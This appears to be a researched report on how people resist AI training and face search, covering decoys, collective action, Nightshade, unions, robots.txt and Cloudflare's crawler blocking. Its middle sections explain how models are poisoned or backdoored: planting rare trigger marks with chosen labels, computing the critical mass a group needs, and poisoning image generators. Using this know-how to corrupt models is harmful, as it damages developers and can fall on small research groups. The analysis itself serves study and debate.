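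Their model covers data used for purposes such as advertising and pricing, not faces, but something similar happens with face recognition. A feature extractor trained on millions of strangers can recognise the illustrator from one picture, even if none of her own photos were in the training data. An image generator that learned to draw bodies from other people's photos needs only her face to make a fake nude. Withholding her pictures from training would change almost nothing about either system. A decorrelated copy of everybody else's photos would not help her either, because the system learned general features of faces from them.

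### Where attackers go next

An abuser who fails to make a fake nude from a cloaked photo may give up, try another photo of the same woman, or choose another woman. Only the first outcome reduces total harm. In Varian's model, an attacker weighs the cost of effort against the gain from success. If the defender's cost-benefit ratio is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. But the model has only one target, and an attacker with a million possible targets can also move on to someone else.

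In the imaginary city of a million with 22,000 victims of AI-made nudes, an opt-in tool used by a tenth of residents would spare 660 people. If 60% of the attackers it stopped targeted someone without the tool instead, 396 others would become victims, leaving 264 fewer victims overall. The risk to each unprotected resident would rise from 2.20% to 2.24%, too small an increase for residents to notice.

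Criminologists have studied displacement, in which crime moves elsewhere, for decades, mostly with burglary, car theft and other street crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras, which included 574 tests for side effects. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the tests. In 27%, crime fell in places or for targets that the measure did not cover. In the few studies that allowed a comparison, less crime usually moved than was prevented.

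Whether attackers can see the protection seems to matter a lot. LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police find a stolen car, and nothing on the outside shows that a car has one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in the American cities where LoJack became available, while other crimes hardly changed. They estimated that the owners who bought it received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and the rest went to other people because thieves had to worry about every car.

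When thieves could tell which cars had LoJack, some thefts moved to other owners. In Mexico, LoJack came only with certain new Ford models in some states. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that the theft risk for these cars fell by 48%. About 18% of the prevented thefts reappeared as thefts of the same models in neighbouring states without LoJack, so most of the reduction remained.

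A hidden transmitter deters car thieves because stealing a car that has one may send them to prison. A cloak is also invisible, but it doesn't help catch anyone, so it doesn't deter attackers in the same way. Someone whose image editor returns a blurred image loses a minute and can try another photo.

Whether an attacker switches to another victim also depends on motive. A man who wants an image of one particular woman has little reason to switch, but a scammer who wants money from anyone does. Even then, attackers displace harm only if something limits how many people they can target. A crawler that copies the whole web displaces nothing, because it was already taking everything it could reach. Similarly, a scammer making calls by hand has to choose between families, but one with software that can call all of them would have called the unprotected families anyway. Cheaper AI may therefore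 reduce displacement, because attackers would already be targeting everyone.

When attackers switch to less protected targets, people may protect themselves too much rather than too little. If protection only redirects a fixed number of attacks to other people, each person gains by being slightly better protected than the others, but their combined effort doesn't reduce the total number of attacks.

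### When people cooperate anyway

The free-rider calculations assume that people consider only their own gains and losses. Experimenters have tested that assumption with games in which contributing helps the group. In a typical game, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. A player gets back only 0.4 of a token for each token contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But if all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens.

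Fairfield and Engel base their hope for privacy on the results of such games. People cooperate far more often than the theory predicts, and groups do even better when members can talk to each other, when the task is framed to encourage cooperation, and when they can penalise those who don't contribute. Fairfield and Engel conclude that communities can manage a shared good like privacy without heavy-handed government intervention.

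The parents of a class of 30 pupils could meet these conditions. They can agree not to post pictures of each other's children, and anyone who breaks the agreement will face complaints from other parents at the school gate. They can also change the framing by routinely asking "Is everyone in this picture happy for me to post it?" instead of "Do I want to share this?" Residents of a city of a million can't talk to everyone who might photograph them, and usually can't find out who posted what.

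Players in the games also know that their choices affect the others, and they can see the size of the pot. A friend who uploads a wedding album may not know that a face search company will copy it, and she will probably never learn if it leads to harm. Explaining the effect might change her behaviour more than a penalty would. Both would be hard to arrange for cloaks, because nobody can tell who has used one.

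Two scholars replied to Fairfield and Engel in the same journal's online edition. Regan (2016), in *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, asked for a clearer idea of what counts as a group, more analysis of the platforms on which groups meet, and more attention to the kind of government intervention privacy might need. Her point about platforms applies to the wedding album, since the platform decides whether to notify the people in it and whether to let them remove a picture.

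Hirsch (2016), in *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, compared users' trust to a fishery, which can recover from some exploitation but will collapse under too much. Companies that collect data without restraint use up trust that they all depend on. A company that held back would bear the cost of doing so while its competitors could keep collecting, so companies face a free-rider problem of their own.

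## Can groups succeed where individuals fail?

Parents protect each other's children when they agree not to post photos of them. Groups can also alter the data that companies collect. If enough people change their photos, drawings or profiles in the same way, a model trained on them may change too, even though no single contribution makes a difference. The number of people needed depends on the group's goal.

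### Decoys in a face database

A cloak does nothing about the unaltered photos that a face search company already holds. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) proposed that other people could crowd those photos out of the search results. Suppose a company has 20 old photos of the illustrator. Volunteers alter photos of themselves so that face recognition software gives them vectors close to hers, then post them publicly under their own names. The company scrapes these decoys like any other photo. When a stranger searches with a new picture of the illustrator, the nearest vectors belong to the volunteers, and the search returns their names.

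The team tested the idea on 19 people from a research collection, with 50 photos of each. They turned every photo into decoys for the other 18 people, mixed decoys with unaltered photos and searched with fresh pictures. The results depended heavily on what the decoys imitated. When all the volunteers copied the vector of the same photo of the protected person, she still came up first in 80 to 90% of searches. When each volunteer copied a randomly chosen photo of her, she came up first in about 20%. Copying the average of all her vectors worked less well against someone who looked only at the first few results, but it took fewer decoys to push her photos out of a longer list of results.

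According to the paper's summary, two to four decoys for each unaltered photo give meaningful protection if the volunteers have the company's own model. The discussion section gives a higher figure, with five or more decoys needed before the right person is no longer the top match in over half of searches. Volunteers usually won't have the model, so the team also computed decoys against two freely available models and tested them on Microsoft's Azure face service. Bringing correct identifications below 10% took 36 decoys per unaltered photo, with alterations more than ten times as strong.

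Each decoy hides only one person, so protecting a whole population takes many decoys. Suppose the average resident of a city has 20 unaltered photos in the database and posts 200 new ones a year. If everyone took part, each resident would have to post 720 decoys, which would take 3.6 years. If only a tenth took part and tried to protect everyone, they would need 36 years. With access to the company's model and three decoys per photo, it would take under four months if everyone took part and three years if a tenth did. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could make face search companies disclose their models. They also point out that a social media company could alter its users' photos automatically, which would remove the need to recruit anyone.

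Volunteers get little protection from their own decoys, and they take on a risk. If one volunteer supplies most of the decoys for a woman whose stalker is searching for her, the stalker may conclude that the volunteer is the woman he saw. Spreading each person's decoys over many volunteers addresses this risk, but somebody then has to keep track of who is protecting whom. The volunteers also need to know where the protected person's vectors lie, and earlier research has shown that such vectors can reveal roughly what a face looks like.

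Even in the small test, when the decoys copied random photos of a person, someone willing to look through 100 results nearly always found a photo of her. She was hidden among many other names, which gives her some deniability, but Evtimov and colleagues say this is not enough for people who must not be found. They also thought companies were unlikely to adopt models that resist such alterations, because those models tend to recognise ordinary faces less well. The two-model system that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a year later avoids that loss of accuracy.

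### How small a group can steer a model

FoggySight needs many decoys because they have to outnumber the photos already in the database. A group needs far fewer members if it can choose something rare to teach the model. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) calculate how large such a group must be. They consider a firm that trains a classifier (software that sorts things into categories) on its users' data, where some of the users agree to alter their data in the same way.

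Suppose a job site uses software to decide which freelancers to recommend. The members of a group all add an unusual mark to their profiles, such as an odd bit of punctuation, and label those profiles "highly qualified", hoping the software will learn to connect the mark with the label. Let α be the group's share of all profiles, and let ξ be the share of ordinary profiles that already carry the mark, so a more unusual mark has a smaller ξ.

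An ideal classifier gives each input the label that most often goes with it in the data. The members therefore have to outnumber only the ordinary profiles that carry their mark, however many others there are. If S(α) is the chance that the software gives the desired label to a profile with the mark, then, in the form that *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives for an ideal classifier,

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

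Suppose the site has a million profiles and the group has 1,000 members, so α is 0.001. If one in 100,000 ordinary profiles already has the mark, about ten ordinary profiles have it in addition to the members' 1,000, and the formula gives a success rate of at least 1 − 999 × 0.00001, or 99%. If one in 2,000 already has it, that is about 500 ordinary profiles, and the guaranteed success rate falls to about 50%.

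The group's critical mass is the smallest share that reaches a chosen level of success. Solving the formula for a 90% success rate gives these sizes on a site with a million profiles.

| Ordinary profiles that already carry the mark | Members that guarantee 90% success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 91,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 500,000 |

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a site for freelancers, using a language model that tagged each with up to ten computing skills. When the group could change both the text and the tags, altering fewer than 125 résumés out of 25,000 was enough to control the model's answers. When members could change only the text, the group needed to alter about a tenth of the résumés that already had the desired skill, or between 1% and 5% of the whole collection. Even then, the model included that skill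 among its answers but did not reliably put it first.

This works well for people who want a platform to notice them, but the illustrator mostly wants to avoid notice. A planted signal affects only inputs that carry it, so it wouldn't affect a stranger's photo of her on a train unless she wore the mark on her face. The theory also covers groups that want a model to ignore a feature of the data, and the critical mass they need depends on how informative that feature is. In facial recognition, the face provides almost all the information. If seeing the face raises the probability of the right name from near zero to near one, the same kind of formula guarantees 90% success only when about 95% of people take part. The theory doesn't describe face search exactly, because a search company can add a person without retraining anything, but 95% is so far from 100 members in a million that the mismatch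 matters little.

Later work has studied less orderly groups. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found in its experiments that members' mistakes in the labels do more damage than their mistakes elsewhere. An organiser might therefore do better with a small group that follows instructions than with a large one that doesn't. The same paper derived limits on what each group can be sure of achieving when several groups use overlapping signals. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) set out a general model of several groups acting on one platform, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extended it to limited amounts of data. The 2026 paper assumes that members are otherwise typical users, and describes this as reasonable when a group forms around something unrelated to the data. The assumption fits poorly for illustrators who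 organise over their drawings, because the drawings are the data.

A group also has to persuade people in advance that its plan will work, because changing one's data can be risky. For example, a freelancer caught adding strange punctuation might lose her account. To meet this need, *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives advance guarantees for several goals. One result implies that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to such groups.

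### Nightshade and the price of scraping

The makers of Glaze also soon saw that protecting artists one at a time would not solve the problem of scraping without consent, according to Chicago magazine. Their second tool, Nightshade, attacks models trained on the pictures it has treated. An artist might treat a drawing of a dog so that it still looks like a dog to people but has the features of a cat to an image generator in training. After training on enough such pictures, the generator draws cats when someone asks for dogs.

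Nightshade poisons one subject at a time. Like a rare mark, it needs few pictures, because poisoned pictures of dogs compete mainly with other pictures of dogs, which are a small part of the billions of images in a training set. Its developers first tried pairing pictures with the wrong captions. This worked on the newest version of Stable Diffusion in 2023, according to both software and human volunteers, but it took too many pictures and a filter could easily catch them. Nightshade improved on this with matching captions and a stronger effect per picture. According to Scientific American, a few hundred treated images could teach a generator that a cat is a dog.

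Shawn Shan, who led the work, told Keegan (2023) in *Meet Nightshade* that artists can't stop a company from taking their pictures, but they can make doing so harmful to the company, which gives it a reason to reach an agreement with them. Ben Zhao, the laboratory's head, was more cautious, telling Scientific American that slower and costlier training could "theoretically" lead companies to pay for images instead of cleaning the ones they scrape.

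Whether it does depends on how easily developers can clean their data. The LightShed detector described earlier missed only about one Nightshade image in 5,000, so artists would have to post 1.5 million poisoned dog images to get 300 past it. Developers could also keep the images it catches because, as Martin and colleagues describe, it estimates the pattern that the tool added and subtracts it. A detector might do worse on images from outside the laboratory, but it would have to do much worse to help the artists, and a developer could retrain it whenever the tool changed.

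*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may stay nearly constant as language models grow. If image generators behave the same way, a developer can't rely on a large training set to dilute the poison, and the filter matters even more.

Developers have said almost nothing about whether poisoned images reach them. 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* reports that MIT Technology Review asked the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and only OpenAI replied. Its spokesperson wouldn't discuss poisoning directly but said the company was always working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". 80 Level took this as a sign that the tools work, but it may equally be a standard company response to any interference. Either way,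 it shows that OpenAI intends to defend its data collection, which is very different from paying for pictures.

No developer has publicly credited Nightshade for a decision to stop scraping or to buy a licence. Some have signed licensing deals, but they also faced lawsuits and needed fresh material. OpenAI changed its conduct in 2025 for a different reason. According to the University of Cambridge, the company announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists after its new image model set off a trend for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and an argument about copyright.

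### What gets in a group's way

Recruitment is harder for some goals than for others, and Hardt and colleagues give a simple rule for when joining pays. Suppose complete success is worth 100 hours of work to an artist and taking part costs her ten, so the cost c is 0.1. If people outside the group enjoy a fraction γ of the benefit without doing anything, she gains by joining only when

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

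If outsiders get half the benefit, the group has to be 20% successful before she should join. From then on everyone else gains by joining too, so the group can grow without further persuasion. But if outsiders get 95% of the benefit, the threshold is 200%, which no group can reach. Nightshade is close to the second case, because a developer that stopped scraping would stop for everyone. People who use Nightshade are probably motivated by anger or solidarity, which the formula leaves out.

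The organisers have to tell thousands of members what to do, and the developer can read the instructions too. A rare mark is powerful because almost nobody else uses it, but that also makes it easy to find. The job site could remove the odd punctuation with a single line of code. The basic theory assumes that the developer trains on whatever it receives and never looks for the group.

Poisoning cannot affect images that companies have already scraped, as Shan agreed when Keegan asked him whether Nightshade came too late for them. A developer worried about poison can use a collection that predates the tool, or return to an earlier version of its model if a new one starts drawing cats when asked for dogs. A poisoning group probably has its best chance with subjects too new to appear in old collections, such as a game character who first appears next year.

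Poison can also harm people who have not wronged the artists. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* warns that the movement to poison AI carries a large risk of collateral damage. A large company can afford a good filter, but a university group training a small model on the same public images may not have one. The damage could then fall mostly on the developers least able to pay artists. Such projects continue, though. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a free typeface meant to spoil AI training on text taken without permission.

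### Strikes, unions and lawsuits

People who don't want to poison anything can withhold their data together. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes these data strikes and coordinated changes to data as ways for users to gain leverage over a company. For general image training, the leverage is small. If a million artists each withdrew 100 pictures, a developer with a collection the size of LAION-5B would lose under 2% of it, and only if it deleted the copies it already had. A strike is more promising when strikers supply something the company needs every week and can't easily replace. *Performative Prediction* mentions research on ride-hailing drivers who coordinate to raise prices.

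Unions have long relied on that kind of dependence. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for nearly five months and won contract terms that restrict how studios use AI. The writers could withhold scripts that the studios needed for the next season. The illustrator sells to many small clients, so she has no employer to strike against, and freelancers who agree on prices can violate competition law. Even the writers' contract binds only the studios and does not stop AI developers from scraping.

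An artists' association can still do things that a crowd of tool users can't. It can pay an engineer to test each new version of Glaze or Nightshade against current filters, and tell members when to stop relying on it. It can reserve some benefits for members, such as legal advice or a share of licence fees, which lowers γ and makes joining worthwhile much earlier. Money can also make up for a lack of members at the start. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) notes that the sociologists who introduced critical mass theory spoke of a minimum number "of people or money", and Hardt and colleagues show how an outside backer could pay for a group's growth until it sustains itself.

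Legal help is perhaps the most valuable thing a group can buy. Suppose it costs $3 million to sue a developer and each artist has lost $2,000. No artist would sue alone. A group of 1,500 would break even if it were certain to win, and a group of 4,500 would if it had a one-in-three chance. Large companies don't have this problem. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its photographs, and Disney and Universal announced in June 2025 that they were suing Midjourney, as the University of Cambridge noted.

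A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, gives individual artists some of the same strength. In the United States, a class action for damages normally includes every member of the class who doesn't opt out. Even an illustrator who has never heard of Nightshade can be included, so a lawsuit can cover far more artists than any voluntary tool has. However, the members need a shared legal claim. They may have one over copied pictures, but copyright protects particular works, not styles, so even Studio Ghibli would have had limited means of objecting to the 2025 imitations of its style.

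Organised bargaining also suits some victims much better than others. Illustrators share an occupation, know each other's names and want something a developer could pay for. A teenager whose classmate has made a fake nude of her may not want anyone to know, and the classmate isn't seeking a licence that a group could negotiate. In her case, the organisations that could act are her school, the platform hosting the picture and the state.

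## Can creators and website owners keep AI crawlers out?

Artists who want to withhold their work from AI developers, alone or in a strike, have to keep crawlers off the sites where they show it. A site owner can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, or configure the server to block them.

### A request or a refusal

A crawler that follows the convention downloads robots.txt before any other file on a site and looks for rules under its own name. These three lines ask the crawlers that collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic to stay off an entire site:

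```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash in the last line covers every page. If the file has only these lines, every other crawler may still copy everything, so the owner has to learn the names of new crawlers and add them. She could write one rule for all crawlers, but that would exclude search engines too. Website owners have used the format since 1994, long before anyone collected pages to train AI models.

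With network-level blocking, the owner's server, or a company that handles its traffic, checks each request and sends back an error instead of the page if it detects a crawler. It can recognise a crawler by the name the crawler gives, its internet address or details of its browser software. Names are easy to fake, and a determined operator can disguise a crawler as an ordinary visitor. Blocking also doesn't stop a person from saving an illustrator's drawings by hand, so it matters mainly for bulk scraping.

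### What artists can do on their own sites

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. Over 97% wanted a way to block crawlers from their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. About 83% had already done something about AI, and 71% of those used Glaze. Others posted less of their work or shared it at lower resolution.

These figures are probably higher than they would be for artists in general. The team recruited through artists' social circles and professional networks and asked participants to pass the survey on. Two of the researchers, Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, created Glaze, and the painter Karla Ortiz, who had tested it, helped with the survey. People in those networks are likely to have heard of Glaze and to worry about AI.

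Most of the artists who had never heard of robots.txt understood it after reading a short explanation, and three-quarters of that group said they would probably use it. But they didn't expect much from it. One doubted that companies undeterred by copyright would heed "a polite notice on a website". Of the 38 artists who had already heard of robots.txt and had a personal website, 27 had not used it there, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

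The team then examined 1,182 personal websites listed by two American artists' associations. According to the study's text, over 78% were on eight hosting services, so most of these artists can control crawlers only as far as their host allows. The shares listed for the eight services add up to only 65%, but the count of 293 Squarespace sites fits the higher total.

| Host | What the artist can change | Sites whose robots.txt turns away an AI crawler |
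|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | An AI opt-out switch | 17% |
| Wix, paid plan | The whole file | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio, Weebly | Search engine access only | 0% |
| ArtStation, Shopify, Wix free plan | Nothing | 0% |
| Carbonmade | Nothing | 100% |

The paid Wix plan gave artists the most control, but none of them had used it, and Liu and colleagues found the interface confusing when they tried it. Squarespace offered a single button, which 49 of its 293 artists had used. Carbonmade gave artists no choice, but it gave all of them some protection by adding a rule against two AI crawlers to everyone's robots.txt file.

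About 20 of the artists used Carbonmade, so roughly 70 of the 920 or so sites on the eight hosts, or 8%, asked at least one AI crawler to stay away. If Squarespace had turned its option on by default, the share would have been about 34%, minus any artists who turned it off. ArtStation and Carbonmade also make automated visitors pass a test, and Weebly blocks two AI crawlers.

Squarespace tells users who turn on the option that their site "won't be scanned to train AI models". The option only adds ten crawler names to robots.txt, so the label could give users the same false sense of security as a cloaking tool whose protection is exaggerated.

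### Who turns AI crawlers away?

Large organisations have the staff to edit their own files, and many reacted quickly. Liu and colleagues followed about 40,000 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024. By the end, 12 to 14% of the biggest sites and 8 to 10% of the rest fully barred at least one AI crawler. Hardly any had done so before OpenAI announced its crawlers' names in 2023.

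Counting sites understates the change because the sites with the most text restricted it fastest. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of web text that developers use for training. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of text from sites that fully barred at least one AI developer or web archive rose from about 1% to between 5 and 7%. Among the largest sources in each collection, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33%. These figures may be too low, since Liu and colleagues found that the software used to produce them misread about 10% of robots.txt files and overlooked many restrictions.

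News publishers account for much of the restriction. HasData's *AI crawler block index* found in 2026 that 56.4% of news publishers bar at least one AI crawler, compared with 10.3% of popular sites in general. Publishers have text that AI developers want, and AI summaries compete with their subscriptions.

Some website owners can also sell access. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the sites that Liu and colleagues followed removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to companies that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, Dotdash Meredith and Stack Exchange. Other removals are harder to explain. More than ten sites owned by the publisher Future dropped the restriction in May 2024, although Future's chief executive said in August that the company had no partnership with OpenAI. A publisher with dozens of sites can use a robots.txt restriction as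 an opening position in a negotiation, but an individual illustrator cannot, because no developer needs her portfolio enough to bargain over it.

Many other businesses want AI crawlers to visit. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the robots.txt files of 600 randomly sampled young software and finance companies on 7 October 2026. Of the 569 with a usable result, 17.9% named an AI crawler, but only 3.2% blocked one that collects training data. Most of the files that named a crawler therefore let it in. These companies want customers to find them, so their choices are weak evidence about artists. The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject because they run a company that sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they fixed their method before collecting the data.

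Websites in general are also increasingly allowing AI crawlers. According to TechnologyChecker's *robots txt AI crawlers blocking report*, which uses Cloudflare data, the share of robots.txt files that fully barred GPTBot rose from 7.15% in September 2025 to 8.11% a year later, while the share that explicitly allowed it tripled, from 2.51% to 7.69%.

### Which crawlers comply?

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers and recorded every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven of them complied with robots.txt. Bytespider, owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, downloaded the file but copied the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks about them, visited once without checking the file, but it complied when the team prompted it through ChatGPT.

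Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a controlled test on a busy site belonging to their university. They posted four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first allowed nearly everything, and the second specified a 30-second wait between pages. The third restricted most crawlers to one part of the site, and the fourth barred most crawlers from the whole site. Eight crawlers, mostly for search engines, were exempt from the last two versions.

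Average compliance fell from 62% for the waiting time to 31% for the partial ban and 26% for the full ban. The 62% figure overstates how far crawlers obeyed the request, because many already left 30 seconds between visits before they were asked to. Under the full ban a crawler could still request robots.txt, so the team measured compliance as the share of its requests that were for that file. The table compares the results with those of Liu and colleagues.

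| Crawler | Operator | Compliance with the full ban (Kim and colleagues) | Result in Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% | Complied |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | Complied |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% | Complied |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 100% | Complied when prompted |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 20% | Did not visit |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% | Complied |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% | Ignored the file |
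| Headless Chrome | Anyone | 1% | Not tested |

The two studies report conflicting results for Apple, possibly because they used different robots.txt files. Apple says Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot when a file names Googlebot but not Applebot. Kim and colleagues' file allowed Googlebot and did not name Applebot, whereas both of Liu and colleagues' files covered Applebot.

The best-known training crawlers honoured a full ban in both studies, but programs that fetch pages for AI assistants did much worse. Of the 23 third-party programs built for ChatGPT's app store that Liu and colleagues tested, 20 never checked robots.txt. Crawlers that do check the file may still act on an old copy. Fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers in Kim and colleagues' data checked it again within a week, so an artist's new rules may take some time to have an effect.

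Headless Chrome is a browser that runs without a screen and can be programmed by anyone to copy a site. Its 1% compliance rate is probably a better guide to small or secretive scrapers than GPTBot's 100%. Compliance figures mostly describe crawlers that identify themselves, which made only 42% of the visits that Kim and colleagues recorded. The rest came from people and from programs with no recognisable name, in unknown proportions. Some scrapers also impersonate trusted crawlers. Kim and colleagues found signs of this for 18 well-known crawlers, including Googlebot, although the numbers were small and the university's own filters had probably removed other impostors. Neither team separately studied the crawlers that gather photos for face search.

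### Cloudflare changes the default

A company that handles traffic for many websites can block AI crawlers from all of them. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. Requests to those sites pass through its network first, so a customer can block AI crawlers by changing a setting, without changing the site itself.

Cloudflare first offered blocking AI crawlers as an option. Liu and colleagues tested the option in October 2024 and found that it blocked 17 AI crawlers, though the company did not publish a list of them. Of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting they could determine, only 107 (5.7%) had switched it on. Cloudflare (2025) announced on 1 July that it would block AI crawlers by default on domains that joined from then on, unless their owners chose otherwise.

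By September 2026, 17% of Cloudflare's sites blocked AI training and fewer than 1% blocked search, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). Cloudflare's default probably explains part of the increase from 5.7%, but the 5.7% figure covers only very popular sites, while the 17% figure covers customers of every size.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in December 2025 that the company had blocked 416 billion AI requests since July (askstudies, *Cloudflare*, 2025). This total doesn't show how much work stayed out of training data, because a crawler may request the same page many times and its operator may already have a copy. The blocks didn't deter developers either. Cloudflare's own review, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), reports that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests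 in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

According to the review, the company's tools also gave publishers leverage, and publishers and AI companies have made more than 50 agreements since 2023. But some of the largest agreements came before the new default, and publishers also had lawsuits and search traffic to bargain over. Nobody has published a fair test, which would compare similar publishers with and without network-level blocking.

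### The Googlebot problem

Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and AI training. Blocking Googlebot outright would keep a site's pages away from Google's models but would also remove the site from Google's search results. Mixed-purpose crawlers like these made more than 36% of the crawler requests in Cloudflare's 2026 review.

Cloudflare (2026) announced a plan on 1 July to let customers set separate rules for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents (programs that visit a page on a person's behalf). A crawler with more than one of these purposes, such as Googlebot, would be subject to the strictest rule that applied to any of them. From 15 September, a site that had refused training would therefore have blocked Googlebot and risked disappearing from Google search.

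Cloudflare dropped that part of the plan before it took effect. Its new "Disallow AI Training" setting blocks crawlers that only collect training data, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. It lets the mixed crawlers in, but publishes a robots.txt rule asking their operators not to train on what they collect. Google and Apple honour such requests, according to *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026). Microsoft plans to do so from early 2027. With these three companies, the site owner again relies on a request. The owner can still choose a full block, but it now shuts out their search crawlers as well.

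The new default is also limited to pages that display advertisements. In its July announcement, Cloudflare promised to block training crawlers on these pages for domains that join after 15 September 2026, reasoning that owners who show advertisements want human visitors. A news site with advertisements gets this protection automatically, but an illustrator whose portfolio has none seems to get it only if she changes the setting.

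Cloudflare has also tried to make requests more precise. A traditional robots.txt rule concerns only which pages a crawler may fetch. Content signals are an added line about what its operator may do with the pages afterwards:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no
```

Cloudflare inserts this line for customers who let it manage their robots.txt. Mehri and colleagues found a content signal on 4.6% of the startup sites. Cloudflare says that a crawler caught abusing the signals will lose its "Verified" status, and with it easy access to a large part of the web, which would hurt a developer that depends on fresh pages. But Cloudflare can see requests for pages, not the training that happens on the developer's own computers, so it would probably have to rely on leaks, lawsuits or the finished model's behaviour to discover a violation.

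### Payment for access

Site owners might accept AI crawlers that paid them. In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private trial of Pay Per Crawl, a tool for creators who wanted an option between blocking AI crawlers and letting them in for free (Computer Weekly, *Cloudflare to let customers block AI web crawlers*). A year later the company moved towards payment based on how often an AI service uses the material, because a crawler may copy an article once and the service may use it a thousand times (TechCentral.ie, *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts*, 2026).

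One artist could earn very little from charging crawlers. If five developers each paid a cent a page to crawl the illustrator's 200 pages, she would earn $10. Payment per use could bring in more, but someone has to trace each answer back to its source. That is feasible when a chatbot looks up a web page and cites it. It is much harder when an image generator has learned from billions of pictures, so payment per use may suit journalists better than illustrators.

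Weiss and colleagues concede that most licences are still negotiated individually and are unlikely to replace all the income publishers lose as search traffic falls. A single technical system for refusing crawlers or charging them could help an artists' association negotiate for its members. No published figures show what an ordinary independent artist earns from paid crawling.

### What blocking costs

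Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google supplies about 88% of websites' referral visits, which makes Googlebot very hard to refuse. The UK's competition authority concluded that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl them. Cloudflare, which has a commercial interest in the argument, quotes that passage in *Google’s AI advantage*.

The trade has also become worse for site owners. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for licensing web content, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google displayed an AI-generated summary, compared with 15% when it did not. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, since people may see them more often for questions that need no further reading.

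Website owners can ask Google not to use their pages for its Gemini models, while staying in its search results, by disallowing the name Google-Extended in robots.txt. Google-Extended is not a separate crawler. Google still collects the pages and decides what the request covers. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that the original version of Google-Extended did not keep pages out of the AI-generated answers in Google's search results.

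Restrictions also affect organisations that train no models. In the largest sources behind C4, Longpre and colleagues found that sites holding 13.3% of the text barred Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of the web for anyone to use, and sites holding 3.2% barred the Internet Archive. Owners have reason to bar them because AI developers train on both collections, but historians, journalists and researchers use them too. Longpre and colleagues traced the history of restrictions through the Internet Archive's old copies of websites, and Liu and colleagues used Common Crawl's. Such studies become harder to repeat as more sites bar these crawlers.

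The restrictions also affect developers unevenly. Sites with 25.9% of the same text barred OpenAI, compared with 4.9% for Cohere and 4.1% for Meta, probably because owners bar the companies they have heard of. Rich developers can buy licences for text they can no longer copy, but university groups usually can't, and they are also more likely than anonymous scrapers to honour a request not to crawl. Longpre and colleagues warn that losing this data will hurt academic research as well as commercial AI.

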